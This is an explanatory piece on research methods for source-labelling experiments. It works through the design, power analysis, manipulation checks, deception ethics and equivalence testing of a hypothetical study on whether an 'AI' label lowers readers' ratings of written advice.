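The criticism applies less to label effects than to the study of secrets. In that study, the two versions of each story described different events, so each pair could introduce its own confound. In a source-labelling experiment, the words are identical under both labels, so an odd text can't by itself create a difference between the labels. It can still make one label implausible, such as an AI label on a childhood memoir. Careful selection matters most when comparing human-written with AI-written texts, because the texts themselves differ.

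Simonsohn is also right that a random-effects term doesn't turn a convenient set of texts into a random sample. The standard error for "articles in general" applies only to articles like those the researchers might have picked, and they rarely say how they picked them. But even when the texts are well chosen, an estimate of an average effect has to allow for variation between them. With five texts and the same standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error can't fall below about 0.09. That may be precise enough to establish that a label can lower ratings, but not to predict how much labels would lower them on average across thousands of articles.

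Selecting stimuli deliberately can also limit the range of stimuli to which a result applies. Before the main experiment in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, 169 people rated how AI-generated a set of synthetic faces looked, from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a face as reliably AI-looking only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its average rating was above 60. The paper documents this selection unusually well, but its results may not apply to synthetic faces that most people mistake for photographs. The researchers concluded from the main experiment, which had 30 participants, that the faces themselves gave viewers no reliable clue to their source. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with selecting faces because they looked AI-generated.

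According to *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs*, simulations suggest that detecting smaller differences may take more than 100 stimuli, but people who have to rate that many may get tired and answer carelessly. Researchers can avoid this by giving each participant only some of the stimuli, as the breakup experiment did when each person read 5 of its 100 texts. Judd and colleagues give an example with 30 participants who each make 15 responses. The experiment covers 15 stimuli if everyone sees the same set, 45 if three groups of ten see different sets, and 450 if every participant sees a different set.

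## A worked design for a source-labelling experiment

Suppose a team wants to know whether an AI label lowers ratings of written advice and, if so, whether readers expect AI advice to be worse or simply dislike getting advice from an AI. One experiment can address both questions, but explaining the effect takes many more participants than detecting it.

### The effect to be estimated

Before choosing any conditions, the team writes down the main effect it wants to estimate, which is the average difference in ratings between the same text labelled as written by a person and labelled as written by an AI. The estimate applies to adults in one country and to advice of 100 to 200 words on everyday problems, such as a dispute with a neighbour. It includes everyone assigned to a label, whether or not they notice it.

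That definition involves comparing ratings of the same text, so every text has to appear under both labels. It covers a whole kind of advice, so the team needs many texts. It also covers everyone assigned, so the team can't drop people who overlook the label.

Participants rate how sound and how helpful the advice is, and how satisfied they would be to receive it, each from 1 to 7. The outcome is the average of the three ratings, because *More than meets the ITT* (Kane, 2024) recommends combining several questions to reduce noise.

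A platform that has to label its AI-written advice would choose a different main effect, the difference between an AI label and no label.

### Conditions and contrasts

The team randomly assigns each participant to one of five groups:

| Group | What participants read above each text |
|---|---|
| Human label | "Written by a person" |
| AI label | "Written by an AI system" |
| No label | Nothing about the author |
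| Human label with record | "Written by a person. Experts judged 32 of 40 texts by our human writers to be sound." |
| AI label with record | "Written by an AI system. Experts judged 32 of 40 texts by our AI systems to be sound." |

Everyone reads four texts by people and four by AI systems, so the five combinations of label and accuracy record give ten cells. A full design would have twelve, but the team never shows an accuracy record without a label, because a record has to belong to some source.

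The team can make the record true by collecting more texts than it needs, asking experts who don't know who wrote each text to judge them, and keeping 40 by people and 40 by AI, with 32 sound texts in each set. But the study can then no longer show which source gives sounder advice, because the selection has made the two sets equally sound. Any remaining difference between the human and AI texts would reflect style or other qualities that the experts did not judge.

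In the table below, the "gap" is the average rating under the human label minus the average under the AI label.

| Question | Contrast |
|---|---|
| Does it matter whether the label names a person or an AI? | Gap without the record |
| Do readers penalise AI? | No label minus AI label |
| Do readers give humans a bonus? | Human label minus no label |
| Do beliefs about accuracy contribute? | Gap without the record minus gap with it |
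| Does anything else contribute, such as distaste? | Gap with the record |
| Do readers prefer one source's writing? | AI-written minus human-written texts, averaged over the groups |
| Does the label matter more for one source's writing? | Gap for AI-written texts minus gap for human-written texts |

*Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment similar to this design. In it, 285 Americans received financial advice written in the style of an AI, a certified planner or an online community, with a correct label, a false label or none. The style of the advice affected ratings more broadly than the label did. The clearest effect of a label was that naming an expert made the source seem more knowledgeable.

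The researchers generated the AI-style advice first and rewrote it by hand in the other two styles, keeping the facts and the recommendation the same. This isolates style, but no planner or online community wrote any of the advice. Each labelling condition had fewer than 101 people, which is too few to detect a typical label effect reliably. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment, treats its eight financial scenarios as fixed, so its conclusions apply to those scenarios and not to financial advice in general.

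### One label for each participant

The study could be much smaller if every participant saw both labels, but participants could then easily guess its purpose and adjust their ratings.

The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2018) reports that Mummolo and Peterson repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. On average this didn't change the results, even when participants could earn money by confirming the hypothesis. *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) reports an objection from a researcher named Sood that participants may not have taken in what they were told. If so, the experiments show less about how people behave when they work out the purpose for themselves.

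de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, deliberately changed participants' beliefs about what the researchers wanted, to see how far behaviour could shift. Across 11 common tasks, the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations. They call typical effects "probably modest", but label effects are modest too. Ratings in the short-fiction experiment by Todasco and Cesare, which also used a scale from 1 to 7, had a standard deviation of about 1.4. On that scale, 0.13 standard deviations is 0.18 points, close to the whole difference that Todasco and Cesare found between their two labels.

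A more recent review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects. Here the obvious precaution is to show each participant only one label. Participants then cannot compare labels, and the team can truthfully tell them that the study is about how people judge advice.

Seeing both labels might also change the effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an earlier experiment in which people read identical Airbnb profiles attributed to a human or an AI. The AI attribution lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. A team studying a website that mixes human and AI advice might therefore prefer to show both labels, because the site's readers would see both.

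### How many participants and texts

The team sets 0.20 points as the smallest effect worth detecting. The average aversion in Zehnle and colleagues' meta-analysis, 0.21 standard deviations, would be about 0.30 points on this scale, so a study that can rule out an effect of 0.20 points can also rule out one of that average size.

It then has to guess how much ratings will vary. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.8 between participants, 0.4 between texts and 1.1 for everything else, which together give a total of about 1.4, as in the short-fiction experiment. Suppose also that the label effect varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.25. With 600 participants in each group, eight ratings from each participant and 80 texts that appear equally often in every group, the variance of the gap is:

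variance = 2 × (0.8² + 1.1²/8)/600 + 0.25²/80 = 0.00264 + 0.00078 = 0.00342

This is the previous section's formula adapted to participants who see only one label. The standard error is the square root, about 0.058, which gives a 93% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.20. Other sizes would give these results:

| Participants per group | Texts | Standard error of the gap | Chance of detecting a gap of 0.20 | Smallest contribution of accuracy beliefs detectable 80% of the time |
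|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 80 | 0.078 | 73% | 0.30 |
| 600 | 8 | 0.102 | Under 50% | Over 0.32 |
| 600 | 80 | 0.058 | 93% | 0.22 |
| 600 | 160 | 0.055 | 95% | 0.21 |
| 1,200 | 80 | 0.046 | 99% | 0.16 |

Eight texts would be far too few, and going from 80 to 160 would barely improve the study. The team therefore chooses 80 texts and 600 people per group, or 3,000 people in all. The study needs this many people because each person sees only one label. If people's reactions to the label vary with a standard deviation of 0.4, showing each person both labels would give an equally precise estimate of the gap with about 290 people, instead of the 1,200 in the two groups without the record.

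The last column shows why explaining an effect is harder than detecting it. The contribution of accuracy beliefs is a difference between two gaps, so it combines the noise from four groups. With a gap of 0.30, the chosen design can reliably detect this contribution only if it makes up at least about three-quarters of the gap. Detecting a contribution of half the gap would take about 1,500 people per group.

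Registered plans for similar experiments have smaller samples. Webb (2026), in *AI & Delegation and Source Labelling*, plans to compare an AI adviser with a bank's adviser, using 150 people in each main group, and puts the smallest detectable effect at 0.32 standard deviations. Webb equates this with a rise in acceptance from 50% to 62%, but groups of that size would detect such a rise only about 56% of the time. DePaemelere, Mollerstrom and Thunstrom (2026), in *Decision making following advice from humans and AI*, plan groups of 240 for an experiment on sharing money and leave the field for the detectable effect blank. The usual calculation gives about 0.26 standard deviations. Either study could easily miss an effect of average size.

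Standard power calculations also tend to ignore that the texts are a sample. Nahar and colleagues used the program G*Power to calculate that their study of fallacious comments needed 470 people. That kind of calculation treats the comments as fixed, so it can't show whether there are enough of them.

*Consumer Responses to Disclosing AI Involvement in Advertising Content Creation*, another registered plan, would use more texts. About 100 people would write four pieces of advertising copy each, and 600 to 800 people would rate six of the roughly 400 pieces each. Pieces by the same writer may resemble one another. The team designing the advice study avoids this by getting its 40 human texts from 40 different people. It also uses several AI systems so that the results don't depend on the style of one.

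Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 papers on decisions made with AI help and found that researchers seldom explain how they chose how much to pay participants. A flat fee at a fair hourly rate is best for this study, because a bonus for matching the experts' judgements could hide any distaste, as the payments in Antoniou's experiment may have done.

### Checking that participants noticed and believed the label

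After the last rating, the team asks three things:

- who the participant was told had written the texts
- who the participant thinks really wrote them
- how many out of 100 texts from the same source experts would judge to be sound, and how likely the source would be to give sound advice on the participant's own problems

Asking earlier would draw attention to the label and might change the ratings. But some people asked at the end may adjust their answers to fit the ratings they have already given.

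The last item shows whether the accuracy record worked. If people who read the record still expect the AI to be less accurate, the remaining gap can't be attributed to distaste. People in the unlabelled group answer only the question about who really wrote the texts, which shows how many of them assumed a human author. Webb's plan includes a similar question.

These checks are most useful in a pilot study, when the team can still make the label more prominent. Kane reports that estimates of inattention in survey experiments often range from 15% to 40%. If 17% of participants miss the label, as in the second breakup experiment, and it doesn't affect their ratings, an effect of 0.24 among the rest becomes 0.20 overall.

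### Why the team keeps people who fail

Dropping participants who can't recall the label, on the grounds that they are unlikely to have responded to it, can bias the comparison between labels. Random assignment makes the groups comparable only as they were assigned. Whether someone passes the recall check can depend on the label they saw, so the people who pass under one label may differ from those who pass under the other.

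The bias can be large even when equal numbers fail in each group. The following example adapts one by Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*. Suppose the label has no effect on anyone's ratings, and readers come in three equally common types:

| Type of reader | Rating under either label | Recalls a human label | Recalls an AI label |
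|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the advice and assumes a person wrote it | 6 | Yes | No |
| Dislikes the advice and assumes an AI wrote it | 4 | No | Yes |
| Remembers the label | 5 | Yes | Yes |

With everyone included, the average is 5 under both labels. A third of each group fails the check. Among those who pass, the average is 5.5 under the human label and 4.5 under the AI label, so excluding those who fail creates a one-point gap that is absent from the full sample.

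Real participants who fail the check can differ just as sharply between conditions, even when failure rates are low and similar. Aronow and colleagues repeated a survey experiment on support for nuclear strikes with 2,733 people. In two of the conditions, 6.4% and 7.5% failed the check, but women made up 24.9% of those who failed in one condition and 63.7% in the other.

Even so, the practice is common. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) examined 75 experimental studies from leading political science journals. In 35 of them, researchers dropped participants or adjusted the analysis based on a variable that was measured after the treatment and could have been affected by it.

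Registering the exclusion in advance stops researchers from choosing it after seeing the results, but the remaining groups may still not be comparable. *AI-framing (Study 9)* (2024), an anonymous plan for an experiment on articles attributed to AI, registers such an exclusion. It would recruit about 720 people in the hope of keeping the 614 it needs after excluding those who misremember the author or the information they read about language models.

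In the advice study, the team therefore analyses all participants in the groups they were assigned to. This measures the effect of displaying the label, including on people who overlook it, which is also what a website's operators would want to know. The team can still remove careless participants with an attention check before assignment, because the label can't affect a check that people take before seeing it.

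Some readers will want to know the effect on people who would notice either label. Aronow and colleagues show how to calculate the range of effects consistent with the data, but this range is often too wide to be useful. If 17% of each group failed the check in this study, the range would extend about 0.6 points on either side of the difference between the groups among those who passed, which is three times the smallest effect worth detecting.

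### False labels, consent and debriefing

Half of the labels in this study are false, because the same text has to appear under both labels. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment that avoided deception. Participants talked to either ChatGPT or another person while deciding how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity, and the researchers truthfully told everyone that the study involved no deception. This approach makes the label more believable, but the advice can then differ along with the label.

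If the team does use false labels, it should choose everyday problems over medical or legal ones, because following mislabelled advice about everyday problems is unlikely to cause serious harm. In the consent form, the team can tell participants that some details will be explained only at the end. It can't tell them that some labels are false, since they would then have reason to ignore every label.

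At the end, the team tells participants who really wrote each text they read and why the study needed false labels. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes a similar debriefing, in which participants learned who their adviser really was and how accurate it had been, and saw the correct answers next to their own.

Participants should then be able to withdraw their data. People who have just learned that a label was false may withdraw more often than others, which would add to the data lost after assignment. The team reports how many people withdrew from each group and, if the numbers are more than trivial, must interpret the results more cautiously.

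### Reading a null result

If the gap isn't significantly different from zero, the label may have no effect, but Kane lists several other possibilities. Participants may have overlooked the label or disbelieved it. They may already have assumed that an AI wrote anything they read online, in which case an AI label would have little more effect than no label. Ratings may already have been too close to the top or bottom of the scale to move further. Or people who like AI may have raised their ratings while others lowered theirs, which would make ratings more spread out under the AI label.

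The study may also have been too imprecise. The team checks this with an equivalence test, which shows whether the data rule out every effect big enough to matter. Before seeing the data, the team has to set the test's limits at the smallest effect worth detecting in each direction, here −0.20 and +0.20.

Suppose the gap is 0.05, with a standard error of 0.06. The ordinary test gives 0.05/0.06 = 0.8, far from significant. The equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one against each limit:

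against −0.20: (0.05 + 0.20)/0.06 = 4.2

against +0.20: (0.20 − 0.05)/0.06 = 2.5

Both statistics exceed 1.645, the cut-off for a one-sided test at the 5% level, so the team can conclude that the gap is smaller than 0.20 in either direction. Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval, from −0.05 to 0.15, lies within the limits. If the standard error had been 0.12, the statistics would have been 2.1 and 1.25. The gap would still not have been significant, but the team couldn't have ruled out an effect of 0.20.

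In the persuasion experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, whether the two labels count as equivalent depends on the limits chosen. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the labels had no effect on persuasiveness. The AI label lowered support by 1.04 points compared with the human label, with a standard error of about 0.94. The weaker of the two equivalence tests has a statistic of 2.1 with limits of 3 points, which counts as equivalence, but 1.0 with limits of 2 points, which is inconclusive.

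In the advice study, if the true gap is zero, the team has a 92% chance of showing that the gap lies within the limits. Showing that accuracy beliefs don't matter is harder. If the record has no effect on the gap, the team has slightly less than a two-thirds chance of showing that the record changed it by less than 0.20, and a change of 0.20 would be most of a typical gap. Establishing the result in the third row of the table below would therefore usually require a larger study.

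| Gap without the record | Gap with the record | What the team can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly above zero | Clearly smaller, and within the limits | Beliefs about accuracy explain much of the label effect. Any distaste is small, or other beliefs offset it. |
| Clearly above zero | Clearly smaller, but still clearly above zero | Beliefs about accuracy explain part of it. Distaste or other beliefs explain the rest. |
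| Clearly above zero | Nearly the same, with a precise estimate of the change | Beliefs about accuracy explain little, provided that participants believed the record. |
| Clearly above zero | Too imprecise to tell whether it changed | The label lowers ratings compared with a human label, but the reason is unknown. |
| Within the limits | Clearly larger, and above zero | A belief that AI is more accurate was hiding distaste or some other objection. |
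| Within the limits | Within the limits | Neither version of the label has an effect as large as 0.20 on advice of this kind. |
| Neither clearly different from zero nor within the limits | Any result | The study can't settle whether the bare label matters. |
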